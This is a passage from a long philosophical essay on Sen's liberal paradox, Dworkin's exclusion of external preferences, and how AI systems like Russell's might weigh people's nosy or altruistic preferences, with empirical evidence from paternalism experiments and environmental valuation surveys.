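Several economists have formalised Nozick's idea by describing a right with a game form, which lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of each combination of actions. Pattanaik and Xu (2006) contrast this with Sen's approach in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*. For Sen, a right depends on the holder's preferences and limits which outcomes society may choose. In a game form, a right consists of what its holder may do and what others may not do to him, whatever anyone prefers. The right to criticise the government, for example, forbids officials to punish people for criticising it.

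Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) argue that Sen's approach often conflicts with the ordinary idea of a right. Geist's shirt example, from their article, shows why. Suppose Anna and Ben get dressed without knowing what the other will wear, and each tries to avoid the worst result. If Anna wears white and Ben wears blue, she gets her last choice. If she wears blue, she gets her third choice at worst, so she wears blue. By the same reasoning, Ben wears white.

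Anna would have preferred the state in which she and Ben both wore white, which differs from the actual one only in the colour of her own shirt. If she has the right, in Sen's sense, to decide between those two states, society has violated it. But nobody stopped her from choosing her own shirt; she only lacked knowledge of what Ben would wear.

The game form describes her right better, but it does not remove the conflict with unanimity. In the case with two copies, both men are free to read or not, without interference, yet they reach a result that both like less than another. *The Liberal Paradox* (1996) considers several close counterparts of Sen's theorem for game forms. According to *On the Libertarian Assignment of Individual Rights* (Gotoh, Suzumura and Yoshihara, 2003), the economists who proposed game forms were trying to describe rights better and did not claim that the impossibility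 would disappear.

Gaertner and his co-authors also asked how a society decides which actions to permit. In a 1992 reply, Sen agreed that the question was important and argued that the relationship between game forms and his own approach depends on the answer. An example from Gotoh and colleagues shows why the answer matters. Nobody disputes that people may choose the colour of their own shirts, but when a smoker and a non-smoker share a public room, one may claim a right to smoke and the other a right to clean air. A game form can represent either right, but it cannot determine which one people should have.

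The theorem takes the line between private and public choices as given, so it does not settle Ruth and Daniel's main disagreement. Daniel thinks his dinner is as private as his shirt. Ruth thinks it is no more private than kicking a dog, because someone else suffers for it. Even Prude might say that he worries about what Lewd will do to other people after reading the book, so Lewd's reading is not just Lewd's business. Farrell, as Gotoh and colleagues quote him, expected this line to remain "a major political issue".

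### Setting some preferences aside

If nosy preferences cause the conflict, one remedy is Blau's proposal to suspend rights when the people involved are meddlers. He defined a meddler as someone who objects to another person's private choice more strongly than he cares about his own, and measured strength by position in a ranking. Prude ranks "nobody reads" first, "Prude reads" second and "Lewd reads" last. His objection to Lewd's reading spans the whole ranking, while his wish not to read the book himself spans only part of it, so he is a meddler. By the same test, Lewd is too.

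If both men lose their rights, the cycle disappears. Only the unanimous preference for Prude reading over Lewd reading remains, so society may give the book to Prude. But Prude then loses his protection against having to read a book he hates, and loses it because of an opinion he may never have acted on. *The Distribution of Rights in Society* also proposes weakening rights to fit the Pareto principle, but admits its solutions have their own deficiencies.

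Blau's test can also fail when more than two people are involved. Take six states, a to f, and three people. One person decides between a and b, another between c and d, and the last between e and f. From best to worst, they rank the states like this:

- the person who decides a and b: f, a, d, e, b, c
- the person who decides c and d: b, c, f, a, d, e
- the person who decides e and f: d, e, b, c, f, a

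All three prefer b to c, d to e, and f to a. Their rights put a above b, c above d, and e above f, which completes a cycle through all six states. Yet nobody is a meddler by Blau's test. The person who decides between a and b, for instance, objects to the other two people's choices, but neither choice is between a state she ranks above a and one she ranks below b.

Sen's own proposal, from 1976, leaves everyone's rights intact and limits the Pareto principle. He suggested that people might not want all their preferences to count. Prude may still wish that Lewd would not read the book, yet think this wish should not affect whether Lewd may read it.

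In Suzumura's account, a person is a liberal if he asks society to count only those of his preferences that are compatible with everyone's preferences about their own private matters. The two men's rights in the book case mean that "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads", which ranks above "Prude reads". A liberal Prude still asks society to count his preference for leaving the book unread over reading it himself, because it fits this order. He withdraws from the count his preference for reading it himself over letting Lewd read it, because that does not fit. Society then no longer counts a unanimous preference for "Prude reads" over "Lewd reads", so Lewd gets the book. The result is the same if only Lewd is a liberal.

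A single liberal is always enough, provided people's rights do not already conflict. The Pareto principle needs everybody's preference, so one person can block it by withholding his own. But the result can depend on who the liberal is. In Blau's example with Anna and Ben, thirteen orderings of the four states, including those with ties, are compatible with their rights. One of these orderings gives x if Anna is the liberal, and another gives z if Ben is. Ben likes x least, and Anna likes z least, so it matters a good deal which ordering society uses.

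I find Sen's proposal more attractive than Blau's, because nobody loses protection for holding an unpopular opinion. But it depends on restraint from the people least likely to show it. Ruth could withdraw her wishes about Daniel's dinner only if she agreed that his dinner was a private matter. Dworkin thought officials should ignore such preferences even when their holders object, but that is a separate question.

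Suzumura also describes a solution that depends on how well off people are. Suppose that Ben is disabled, and everyone agrees that he is worse off than Anna in all four states. Anna's right would let her choose x, Ben's worst state, over y, his best. If people may not use their rights when doing so would leave the worst-off person even worse off, Anna cannot insist on x, and society chooses y. This may be fair to Ben, but it makes Anna's control over a private matter depend on how her choice affects him.

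One way to avoid the conflict is to assume that people do not have rankings like Prude's and Lewd's, which means dropping the condition of unrestricted domain. Many societies may be tolerant enough for this to be roughly true, but a right is most useful when the neighbours are not tolerant. List (2004), in *The impossibility of a Paretian republican*, finds that a version of the theorem also applies to the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican idea of freedom, and that republicans cannot easily escape it by restricting preferences. One would expect this, since republicans want a person's freedom to be secure even without other people's good will.

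### Answers from Mill

John Stuart Mill believed both that people should have an absolute right to run their own lives where they do not harm others and that utility is the final test of every moral question. He therefore seems to face a particularly severe form of Sen's problem. The political theorist Jonathan Riley argues that Mill can avoid it if society uses the Pareto principle to choose a code of rights, and then to assess the choices people make within that code, but not to override the code case by case.

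Riley also distinguishes having a right from how someone uses it. Society can respect Prude's right to choose whether to read the book without holding that it is better for the book to go unread than for Prude to read it. If Prude decides not to read it and Lewd decides to read it, both have acted within the code, and their shared preference for Prude, not Lewd, to read it gives nobody a reason to interfere.

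The hard part is choosing the code. If everybody must prefer it to the alternatives, Prude may hold out for a code that bans the book. *Constitutional and Liberal Rights* (1996) finds that rights all members of a community agree to in a constitution can produce a similar paradox. If the drafters choose the right actions to protect, however, such cases should be rare and the losses small. This seems plausible for novels and wall colours, but it is less reassuring for meat, where people disagree about whether eating it deserves protection at all.

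Tarrant (2004), in *Did John Stuart Mill Reconcile Commitment to Liberty*, argues that Mill does not equate utility with satisfying whatever preferences people happen to have. By making their own choices, including bad ones, people develop new preferences and are glad to have replaced the old ones. Mill thought it better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied, because Socrates knows both kinds of life and the fool knows only his own. On this view, the Pareto principle gives Prude's and Lewd's present rankings too much authority, and liberty matters because it lets people improve on such rankings.

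Lewd could try to use this argument against Prude, who has never read the book and so also knows only one side of the question. Perhaps Prude should have to read it. Tarrant's Mill can answer that people develop their preferences by choosing for themselves, which Prude would not be doing if someone forced him to read the book. But Ruth could say that her preferences are already well developed, because she used to eat meat, gave it up after much thought, and is glad she did. Daniel may have thought just as carefully and kept eating steak, and Mill's test does not settle which of them is right.

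### Agreement and fighting

The theorem identifies a real conflict between two attractive principles. Every serious reply requires giving something up, usually the idea that society should follow every unanimous preference. In his later article *Rights*, Sen (1996) suggests that thinking about the paradox can affect how people form their preferences when their lives depend on one another. For example, someone who sees the problems his nosiness causes may decide to be less nosy.

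But people with nosy preferences will not necessarily fight. The cycle arises because Prude and Lewd agree about something, whereas Ruth and Leo, in the simple model of the last section, agree only that they would like more money. Any change in how much meat the world eats pleases one of them and displeases the other, so the Pareto principle never applies to it, and no cycle arises. A law that lets everyone choose their own dinner is therefore consistent, even though Ruth is disappointed when Daniel eats steak.

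Prude and Lewd might fight too, but it would be because Prude wants the book unread and Lewd wants to read it, not because of the preference they share. That disagreement could exist without any paradox. The theorem uses only rankings, which show what people prefer but not how much they would give up for it. A man who is mildly annoyed by Lewd's books and a man who would burn down the bookshop can rank all the states in the same order.

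## Should preferences about other people's lives count in collective decisions?

Sen relied on people like Prude to withdraw their own nosy preferences. Dworkin's rule applies without their consent, and it excludes kind external preferences as well as cruel ones.

Dworkin was arguing against the usual form of utilitarianism, which holds that the best policy is the one that satisfies people's preferences most in total, weighted by strength. He thought the theory owed its appeal to equality, since a duke's wish for a quiet street counts for no more than an equally strong wish of his cook's. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he argued that counting external preferences, which are wishes about what other people should have, destroys this equality. What the cook gets would then depend partly on whether her neighbours like her or approve of how she lives. A policy that wins only because of such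 wishes may satisfy more preferences overall, but officials cannot tell the losers that it treated them as equals.

A ballot does not show why a voter marked it, so a democracy cannot discard the part of each vote that reflects preferences about other people's lives. Dworkin's remedy was to give individuals rights, which take a decision away from the majority where dislike or disapproval would probably determine the outcome, as it might in a vote on banning an unpopular religion.

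### The pool and the theatre

In Dworkin's pool example, from a New York Review of Books essay that became a chapter of the book, a town has to choose between a pool and a theatre. To illustrate his worry with invented numbers, suppose that of 100 voters, 30 swim, 40 go to plays and 30 do neither. If people vote only for what they would use, the theatre wins by 40 to 30. But if the other 30 vote for the pool because they admire athletes, the pool wins by 60 to 40, and each swimmer has in effect gained a second vote from someone who never swims.

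The theatregoers lose by the same margin if those 30 don't care about athletes and vote for the pool because they think plays are immoral. Dworkin excluded preferences based on admiration for one group as well as those based on contempt for another, because both can have the same effect on the count.

### Two law schools

The essay's main example had higher stakes. In 1945 the University of Texas law school rejected a black applicant named Sweatt because state law admitted only whites. In 1970 the University of Washington law school rejected DeFunis, a Jewish applicant whose scores would have got him in if he had been black, Filipino, Chicano or American Indian. Many lawyers thought that if Texas was wrong to use race, Washington was too.

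Dworkin began by making the strongest case he could for Texas. He imagined an admissions committee with no prejudices of its own, which notices that commercial law firms need more white lawyers but cannot afford to hire black ones because doing so would lose them business. It also expects alumni to give much less if the school admits a black student. The committee may deplore both facts and still conclude that the community as a whole gains by excluding Sweatt. Washington could argue in the same way that more black lawyers would serve black communities better and reduce social tensions, and that these gains outweighed the loss to DeFunis.

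The two arguments differ in where the gains come from. DeBell (2006) explains in *Affirmative Action in Higher Education* that alumni gifts would fall and firms would turn black lawyers away only because white people had less respect for black people. Texas's argument therefore fails without that contempt, whereas Washington's doesn't require anyone to think less of DeFunis.

Dworkin thought neither DeFunis nor Sweatt had a right to a place at law school. Each had a right to have the school take his interests as seriously as anyone else's, but that is not a right to an equal share. If a parent has one dose of medicine for two children, one dying and the other merely uncomfortable, tossing a coin does not show equal concern for them. DeFunis was turned away to meet other people's needs, whereas Sweatt was turned away because of what other people thought of him.

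### Has anyone voted twice?

Dworkin called counting the non-swimmers' votes a form of double counting, but the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart disagreed in 1979. Each of the town's 100 people has one vote. If officials throw out the votes of the 30 non-swimmers who admire athletes, they ignore 30 people who care about the result. In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) quotes Hart's word for this, "undercounting", and largely agrees with him. The charge of double counting persuades only people who have already decided that these votes should not count.

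Dworkin replied that the phrase was "meant to summarize the argument, not to make it". He restated the argument in *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981). One defence of pornography is that censorship does more harm than good in the long run. Dworkin wanted a defence that would hold even if censorship did more good than harm, because a majority that finds pornography disgusting might well be happier without it. He therefore had to explain why the majority's disgust should not count.

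Dworkin gave two examples. In the first, Sarah has admirers who want her preferences to count for twice as much as anyone else's. If officials give weight to the admirers' wish, Sarah's preferences count for more than other people's in a procedure that was supposed to weigh everyone's equally. In the second, a Nazi wants Aryans to have more of their preferences satisfied, and Jews fewer, because of who they are. A utilitarian believes that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so she must believe that the Nazi is wrong. Dworkin argued that she therefore cannot treat the Nazi's wish as one more preference to satisfy, like a wish for a swimming pool, because she would be using her own political theory to put a competing one into practice.

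*External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (*Utilitas*, 1994) questions whether this is a contradiction. If officials count the Nazi's preference and it wins, it wins because it satisfies the most preferences, which is a utilitarian reason. The Nazi wanted to win on the grounds that his theory was true, and the procedure does not support that claim. The article also notes that Dworkin's argument might create so many rights against other people's aims that the idea of a right would become trivial.

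Chang agrees that people can, without contradiction, think a theory false and still think they should give weight to the wishes of those who believe it. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, for example, reject fairness as a guide to policy but would count people's "tastes for fairness" like any other taste. But Chang finds it strange that officials who do this have to find out which moral views are popular and then make some people's lives worse to satisfy views they themselves believe are wrong.

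So Dworkin did not show that utilitarians must ignore external preferences. Whether they should depends on why they add up preferences. Harsanyi, an economist, had argued in 1953 that a just society is one that a self-interested person would choose without knowing who she would be in it. She might turn out to be one of the athletes' admirers, so she has a reason to want their votes counted. But if utilitarians add up preferences in order to show every citizen equal concern and respect, they have a good reason to leave out preferences that deny somebody that respect.

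### When the majority is large enough

The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a small minority whose mere presence disgusts a large and very prejudiced majority. A utilitarian who counts the disgust may have to recommend removing the minority. The utilitarian R. M. Hare answered that such cases are fantasies, because no real Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews so intensely that his desire outweighed their suffering.

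Chang points out that the desire need not be intense if enough people have it. Suppose expulsion takes 10,000 units of satisfaction from each victim and gives each bigot only one. With 10,001 bigots for every victim, the bigots' total gain exceeds the victims' total loss. Even if the bigots' wishes had a hundredth of the normal weight, their gain would still outweigh the loss with just over a million bigots for every victim, and a large country with a very small minority could reach that ratio. Chang concludes that the weight has to be zero.

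The same arithmetic is also a problem for another account of rights. Regan (1978), in *Glosses on Dworkin*, suggests that a right gives extra weight to the preference it protects. A right to stay in one's home might multiply the weight of the victim's wish by ten. In the example, 100,001 bigots per victim would still be enough to outweigh that wish. Regan accepts that some rights may be so weak that small gains for everyone else outweigh them.

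Excluding all external preferences stops bigots when they want to be rid of people they despise. But it doesn't protect a minority whose land the majority wants for its own houses, because that is a personal preference. Sartorius (1981), in *Dworkin on Rights and Utilitarianism*, complains that Dworkin comes too close to utilitarianism to take rights as seriously as he should. This case supports the complaint, because the minority presumably has a right to its land whatever the majority's motive.

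### Leaving out only the cruel ones

Harsanyi later proposed a narrower exclusion, in an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond*. He would exclude only antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians care about satisfying other people's preferences because they feel goodwill towards everyone, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of spite. The sadist remains a member of the moral community, though not "with his whole personality", so officials ignore his sadistic preferences but still count his others, such as a wish for a good dinner.

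Harsanyi also thought officials should satisfy people's true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. This would remove some hostile preferences before the exclusion applied. A man who wants to expel his neighbours because he believes a rumour that they poison wells would no longer want to if he knew the rumour was false.

His rule is attractive because it still counts most kind preferences, but kind preferences can also lead to unequal treatment, as Dworkin's example of the orphans showed. Chang describes a white man who is pleased when black people succeed but more pleased when white people do. He is not malicious, yet a million people like him could shift many jobs and school places towards white people. Harsanyi came to think this was a real problem, and by 1988 he accepted Dworkin's exclusion of all external preferences.

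A rule against malice would still count many nosy preferences. A mother who begs the state to stop her grown son marrying outside the faith may be acting entirely from love. The economist James Mirrlees, quoted in Sen and Williams's introduction, has a different test. He would ignore a person's distress about what someone else reads if the distressed person "could just decide not to be unhappy" about it. That may exclude Prude's distress, but not the mother's or Ruth's, because neither can simply decide to stop minding.

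### Laundering

The philosopher Robert Goodin calls it "laundering" when officials leave out or correct some preferences before adding up the rest. In *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, Goodin (1995) compares this with a system of rights. Rights forbid bad policies whatever people want, while laundering removes bad reasons from the calculation itself. He prefers laundering because people can suffer humiliation even when the government rejects a policy. If a government weighs the pleasure that racists would get from segregation and then rejects segregation by a narrow margin, it has already insulted its black citizens.

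Goodin tries to justify laundering by appealing to what people want. People who lack information sometimes make choices that do not reflect their preferences. Sometimes they wish they had different preferences, like a smoker who would rather not crave cigarettes. They may also have deeper preferences they do not admit to, like a driver who will not fasten his seat belt although all his plans depend on his staying healthy. And they may agree to give up their nosy preferences if everyone else does the same. When these arguments are not enough, Goodin relies on Harsanyi's argument from goodwill.

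He even tries to find a hidden preference of this sort in the sadist. He argues that kicking a man satisfies the sadist more than kicking a dog only because society recognises that a man has greater dignity. The sadist therefore needs the law to uphold human dignity, and officials serve this deeper preference by refusing what he asks for. But this shows only that the sadist needs society to respect people in general, and he could still want an exception for his own victims.

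People also launder their own preferences when they decide things together. In Thai villages, anthropologists found that people often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because the good of the community came to matter more to them as the meetings went on. Goodin welcomes this, but it is nearly the reverse of what Dworkin wanted, because the villagers set aside some of their personal preferences and voted on their views about what was good for everyone. A vegetarian village that debates this way might well ban meat.

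Goodin proposes a modest rule that no legislator may give contempt for a group of citizens as a reason for a law. Members of the United States Congress already may not insult one another in debate or disparage any state of the Union, and he would extend this courtesy to citizens. Legislators could still vote for a law out of contempt, and Goodin admits that the rule would be little more than a polite fiction. He values it because people's dignity depends so much on symbols.

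### The ascetic and the recycler

Many preferences about a person's own life depend on her views about other people. If someone wants less of a good on condition that others get more, Dworkin thought officials should not count this wish either, because it rests on a moral theory about what others should have. Chang objects with the example of an environmentalist who spends her Saturdays sorting rubbish and is glad to do it. If officials ignore the satisfaction she gets from acting on her principles, they have to treat her Saturdays as pure waste and try to make her recycle less. Nobody would accept ignoring this kind of satisfaction elsewhere. Chang quotes the economist Michael Hanemann, who remarks that no economist estimating the demand for fish ever left out Catholics because they ate it from a sense of duty.

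Chang proposes counting people's preferences about their own lives, even those they hold for moral reasons, and leaving out only what they want for other people. Ruth's wish to eat no meat then counts in full, although it comes from her beliefs about animals. So does her wish not to see carcasses in shop windows as she walks to work. Her wish that Daniel give up steak does not count.

This gives a sensible result in Ruth's case, but it may let in some of the preferences Dworkin most wanted to exclude. The white student who wants white classmates also has a preference about his own life, rooted in his opinion of others. If officials count the recycler's satisfaction, they need a further reason not to count his. They could say that his preference, unlike hers, rests on contempt. But then they are judging whether the underlying view is good, as well as whether the preference is personal.

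Some preferences are both personal and external. DeBell's example is a football fan who wants other people to come to the match because he enjoys being part of a large, enthusiastic crowd. Dworkin conceded that no practical test can always separate the personal part of a preference from the external part. That is another reason he relied on rights to protect people from the effects of external preferences, rather than expecting officials to sort millions of motives.

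### The abolitionist

Someone who is neither a slave nor a slave owner may want slavery to end everywhere. Her preference is external and universe-wide, and slave owners would consider it extremely nosy. Dworkin's rule excludes it just as it excludes the bigot's.

Suppose a society has 100 people, of whom 10 are slaves, 20 own them and 70 have no personal stake but want slavery abolished. If everyone had a vote and officials counted all preferences, abolition would win 80 to 20, but slavery would win 20 to 10 if they counted only personal preferences.

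A utilitarian would reply that officials should measure how strong preferences are, and slaves have far more to gain from freedom than owners have to lose. If freedom is worth 100 units to each of 10 slaves, and each of 20 owners would lose 10, abolition wins by 1,000 to 200 even without counting the abolitionists' preferences. But this makes freedom depend on the ratio of owners to slaves. If more than 100 owners shared the work of 10 slaves, slavery would win again.

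Dworkin gave a better reply in a letter to The New York Review of Books, after a reader pointed out that welfare programmes and charity also rest on external preferences. He distinguished an official who argues that a policy is just from one who argues that most people think it is just. Only the second argument relies on external preferences. Whether a fair welfare programme is justified does not depend on majority support, and an official can abolish slavery because it is a terrible injustice, without asking how many people agree.

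The abolitionist should welcome this. She was offering an argument for ending slavery, and counting her as one more person who disliked it would miss her point. If her argument depended on 70 people disliking slavery, it could fail a few years later, when 70 people might like it.

But a missionary can offer an argument too. He believes that souls are at stake, and he wants officials to save them for that reason, not merely because salvation is popular. Under Dworkin's distinction, officials should listen to both arguments and act on the sound one, but the distinction doesn't determine which one is sound. Leaving external preferences out of the count moves the dispute to which ideals are right, and the abolitionist and the missionary may be equally certain about that.

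The problem is worse when the victims are not counted. Slaves at least have personal preferences that a fair official would include. The cattle on Leo's farm do not vote, and most utilitarian policy calculations cover only human beings. If officials exclude Ruth's wish as external and do not count the animals directly, the calculation leaves the animals out entirely. The same is true of people who will be born centuries from now. An official who ignores external preferences therefore needs some other way to include everyone a policy can hurt.

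### Machines that add up preferences

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building AI systems that try to satisfy human preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he asks what such a machine should do about people who care, for good or ill, how other people fare. His model has two people, Alice and Bob. Each has a level of well-being of their own, w for short, and Alice's overall utility is

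w(Alice) + C × w(Bob)

where C is how much Alice cares about Bob. It is positive if she is kind, zero if she is selfish and negative if she enjoys his misfortune. Bob's utility has the same form, with his own number, D, for how much he cares about Alice. A machine that maximizes the sum of their utilities is then maximizing

(1 + D) × w(Alice) + (1 + C) × w(Bob)

The weight on Bob's well-being is one plus the weight Alice gives it. Dworkin objected to this kind of dependence, in which what Bob gets depends on how Alice regards him. Suppose Bob gives Alice's well-being a weight of D = 0.5, while she gives his no weight at all. If well-being rises with the logarithm of resources, the machine gives Alice 60% and Bob 40%, because he cares about her and she does not care about him. Russell acknowledged that this might look unfair, but pointed out that Alice could be Bob's newborn daughter.

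Cruelty is a more serious problem for the machine. If 100 people each give Bob's well-being a weight of −0.01, a very mild dislike, the total weight on it falls to zero. If one more person joins them, the machine will make Bob worse off even when nobody else's own well-being improves. Russell, following Harsanyi, thought designers could reasonably, if cautiously, have the machine ignore such preferences.

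With that change, a person's weight can't fall below one, but it can still rise. If 100 people are mildly fond of Carol, at 0.01 each, her well-being counts twice as much as that of someone nobody knows. If everyone cares equally about everyone else, all the weights rise together and the machine makes the same choices as before. So leaving out kind preferences as well would only stop popular people from getting more than others. Parents would object, because they want their children to come first and would think a machine that ignored this had misunderstood them.

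Russell noticed that envy and pride behave much like sadism in such a model. If Alice enjoys being better off than Bob, she gains whenever he loses. A machine that ignored envy and pride would be ignoring very common preferences, such as wanting the largest house in the street.

The formula cannot represent Ruth's wish, because C measures how much a person cares about others' well-being and her wish is about their conduct. The missionary's C would be large and positive, so the machine would classify him as very kind, although he might want the machine to close every rival temple. Sorting people into kind and cruel therefore does not address nosy preferences.

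*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system follow standards suited to its role, such as that of an assistant, instead of trying to satisfy everyone's combined preferences. The people the system affects should agree on those standards. A good assistant would presumably not help Prude take away Lewd's book, however strongly Prude felt about it. But Prude would also take part in negotiating the standards, and he could raise his preference about what Lewd reads there.

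### Counting and stopping

All these proposals specify which preferences a fair official, or the designer of a fair machine, should leave out when adding them up. Leaving them out may achieve little. The Texas law school can give no weight to its alumni's prejudice and admit Sweatt, but the alumni can still stop giving money.

Goodin sees the same difficulty in democracies. Any limit on majority rule lasts only as long as the majority tolerates it, because majorities can amend constitutions and replace politicians who defend such limits. He thinks people often do tolerate them, partly because they want the same tolerance from others. That reason is weaker when the majority will never need the minority's tolerance, and then only moral principle protects the minority.

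It is weaker still for a government or company so powerful that it doesn't need anyone's tolerance. Such an actor does not have to submit its wishes to a collective decision. Telling its leaders that their preference about how everyone lives carries no weight in a fair procedure gives them no reason to stop unless they already care about the procedure, and a missionary among them may think that saving souls matters more than the procedure does.

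This applies to good causes too. Britain sometimes sent warships, at great expense, to stop other countries' slave ships without first getting those countries' consent.

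## How common and how strong are these preferences?

A country may spend a lot to change how strangers live, as Britain did with its patrols, but most people with opinions about how strangers live never spend anything to act on them.

The evidence suggests that external preferences are very common and mostly weak. Many concern people nearby, and some hardly change when a hundred times as many lives are at stake. A few people, and occasionally a whole country, have made large sacrifices for them. But researchers have not observed people making choices about distant galaxies, so any estimate of preferences about the whole universe is a guess based on much smaller cases.

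### Choosing for a stranger

Real laws are a poor guide to nosy preferences, because people usually have several reasons for supporting a law. A voter may want a higher tax on alcohol because drunk drivers endanger her, not because she minds what other people drink. *What Motivates Paternalism* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) reports a 2018 experiment in Cologne that removed such reasons. In it, 303 participants decided which payments a stranger could choose from. One menu offered €15 in six months, or €2 today and €12 in six months, or €4 today and €2 in six months. The last option is a bad deal, since anyone who takes it gives up €9 in total to get €4 immediately. Participants could keep all three options or remove one or two.

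Their own pay did not depend on what they removed. They could advise the stranger against an option without removing it. The stranger also ranked all three options without knowing which were available, so removing one could not spare him effort or temptation and could change only what he received.

Across four such menus, participants removed the least patient option 32.7% of the time, the middle one 11.6% of the time and the most patient one 5.1% of the time. About 38% never removed an option, and 45% consistently imposed a minimum level of patience on strangers.

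Few of them seem to have been hostile. When they could raise or lower another stranger's pay by a euro at no cost to themselves, 86% raised it. Those who raised it removed the least patient option as often as the whole group did. Most thought their restrictions helped the stranger.

Ambuehl and his co-authors found that patient people imposed more patience on strangers, as if they wanted strangers to live up to their own ideals. If people had been protecting strangers from a weakness they knew in themselves, as a smoker might hide a friend's cigarettes, those who made impatient choices of their own should have restricted most. The people who restricted choices also wrongly assumed that strangers would choose much as they did. But they took some account of what the stranger wanted, and were stricter with people who said they were impatient and unhappy about it than with people who were content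 to be impatient.

These preferences can extend to people in other countries. The participants also gave their views on policies for a neighbouring country, such as higher taxes on alcohol. Those who had restricted strangers in the laboratory tended to favour restricting people in that country too, and light drinkers supported the alcohol tax more than heavy drinkers did.

The experiment is good evidence that nosy preferences are common, at least among volunteers in one German laboratory, but it provides little evidence of how strong they are. Participants could remove an option without paying anything, and someone who did so might not have paid even fifty cents to do it. Still, weak preferences can matter a lot when people can act on them without giving anything up, as those who write the rules often can. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) studies a related case in which experimental policymakers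 and the people they govern have different information. Many parents and officials are in that position, and it can be hard to tell whether they are imposing their ideals or using what they know.

### Paying for a distant coast

One way to measure the strength of these preferences is to ask what people would give up to satisfy them. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound. The state of Alaska wanted to know how much the damage mattered, in dollars, to Americans who had never fished or sailed there. Economists use the term "passive use value" for the value people place on something they have no direct involvement with. Charles's wish about the snail darter is a similar preference.

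In *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use*, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues (2003) describe the survey they ran for the state. Interviewers visited a random national sample of homes, and about 75% of eligible households took part. In each interview, which lasted about 40 minutes, the interviewer described the damage and a plan to prevent another such spill by having ships escort tankers. The interviewer then asked whether the person would vote for the plan if it added a one-time charge of $10, $30, $60 or $120 to their taxes. A second question raised or lowered the amount depending on the answer.

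Support was 67% at $10 and 34% at $120. From the answers to both questions, Carson and his co-authors estimated that the median household would pay about $30. Roughly 29% would pay less than $5, and fewer than 9% more than $250. Multiplying $30 by the number of English-speaking households gave $2.8 billion. Exxon later settled with the state and federal governments for $1 billion in damages.

About a third of respondents thought they were likely to visit Alaska, so some may have wanted to protect the coast for a future holiday. But in the statistical model, these people would pay only about 27% more than otherwise similar people who did not expect to go. Most of the money offered apparently came from people who did not expect to see the coast.

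The total is large because there were so many households. A typical respondent had an income of about $28,000, so $30 was about 0.1% of a year's income. Using income in place of wealth in Ruth's formula gives a θ of about 0.001, compared with the 0.5 assumed for her. The comparison is rough because Ruth's wish covers the whole world, and Prince William Sound is a small part of it.

Only 17 of 1,043 respondents agreed to pay more than 1% of their income, and only 3 agreed to more than 2%. These counts are weak evidence that few people cared intensely, because the highest amount the interviewers mentioned was $250, which is less than 1% of any income above $25,000. Someone with an income of $50,000 who would have sold his house to save the Sound would have given the same answers as someone willing to pay $251. The survey is therefore informative about ordinary people but nearly useless for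 finding fanatics.

Nobody had to pay, either. The researchers tried to avoid overestimating, for example by counting "not sure" as a vote against. When another organisation repeated the survey nationally two years later, the estimates were almost identical. But this shows only that people gave stable answers, and they might give the same generous answer twice and still not pay if asked to.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

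Another well-known survey from the same period casts more doubt on what such answers mean. William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If people had valued each bird equally, the last group would have offered a hundred times as much as the first.

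Perhaps people were paying to support a good cause and hardly cared how many birds it saved. Preferences like this are satiable, so they should cause little trouble in a rich world. Someone who would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000 has little reason to fight over what happens in the billionth galaxy once things are going well in the first few.

Perhaps, though, people care about every bird but cannot picture so many. Each group saw only one number, so nobody could notice that the answers were inconsistent. If Ruth saw all three numbers together, she might well decide that 200,000 birds deserved much more money than 2,000. People who think hard about such questions, or who have advisers to do it for them, may therefore have preferences that depend much more on scale than the survey answers did.

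The Alaskan survey gives some support to this second explanation. According to the model, people who expected a great deal more damage than the Exxon Valdez caused would pay about 2.4 times as much as similar people who expected the same damage as it caused. Those who thought the escort ships would do no good would pay only about a sixth as much as those who thought the ships would prevent most of the damage. So people did care what happened to the coast, and were not just paying for a gesture. But Carson and colleagues did not assign these beliefs at random, and someone who loves the sea may both expect more damage and be willing to pay more to prevent it.

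### Does wealth make people care more?

Under the logarithmic formula, people would pay the same share of their wealth for a wish about the world however rich they became. In the Alaskan survey, richer people offered more dollars but a smaller share of their income. The model implies that doubling a household's income raises what it would pay by only about 22%. This may be because people were thinking about a fair contribution to a public programme, and did not think a rich family should contribute much more.

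Evidence from politics seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, Enke, Polborn and Wu (2023) argue that as people get richer, they give more weight to their values relative to their material interests. They surveyed 1,198 Americans, roughly 500 Democrats, 500 Republicans and 200 independents. Each respondent divided 100 points among ten issues according to how much each issue would affect their vote. Five issues were economic, such as taxes and health care, and five were social, such as abortion and immigration.

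People with household incomes below $10,000 gave each of the five social issues about 8.4 points on average, or about 42 in total. People with household incomes of at least $150,000 gave each issue about 1.1 points more, or about 47.5 in total. This 13% increase is small for such a large difference in income. The gap between the least and most religious respondents was about 3 points per issue, nearly three times the gap between the poorest and richest.

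Voting records fit the same pattern. In data on the 2016 presidential election, moral conservatives were more likely than moral liberals to vote Republican, and the difference was larger among the richest third of voters (60 percentage points) than among the poorest third (46 points). Rich moral liberals were also more likely to vote Democratic, against their economic interests, than poor moral conservatives were to vote Republican, by more than 20 points.

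These values differ somewhat from external preferences. A gay voter who gives all his points to gay rights may be protecting his own marriage, and a voter who gives all hers to higher taxes on the rich may be thinking of poor strangers. A single vote is also very unlikely to decide an election, so a millionaire can vote for higher taxes with little risk of raising her own tax bill. She may care about her values more than a poor voter does, or she may simply enjoy expressing them.

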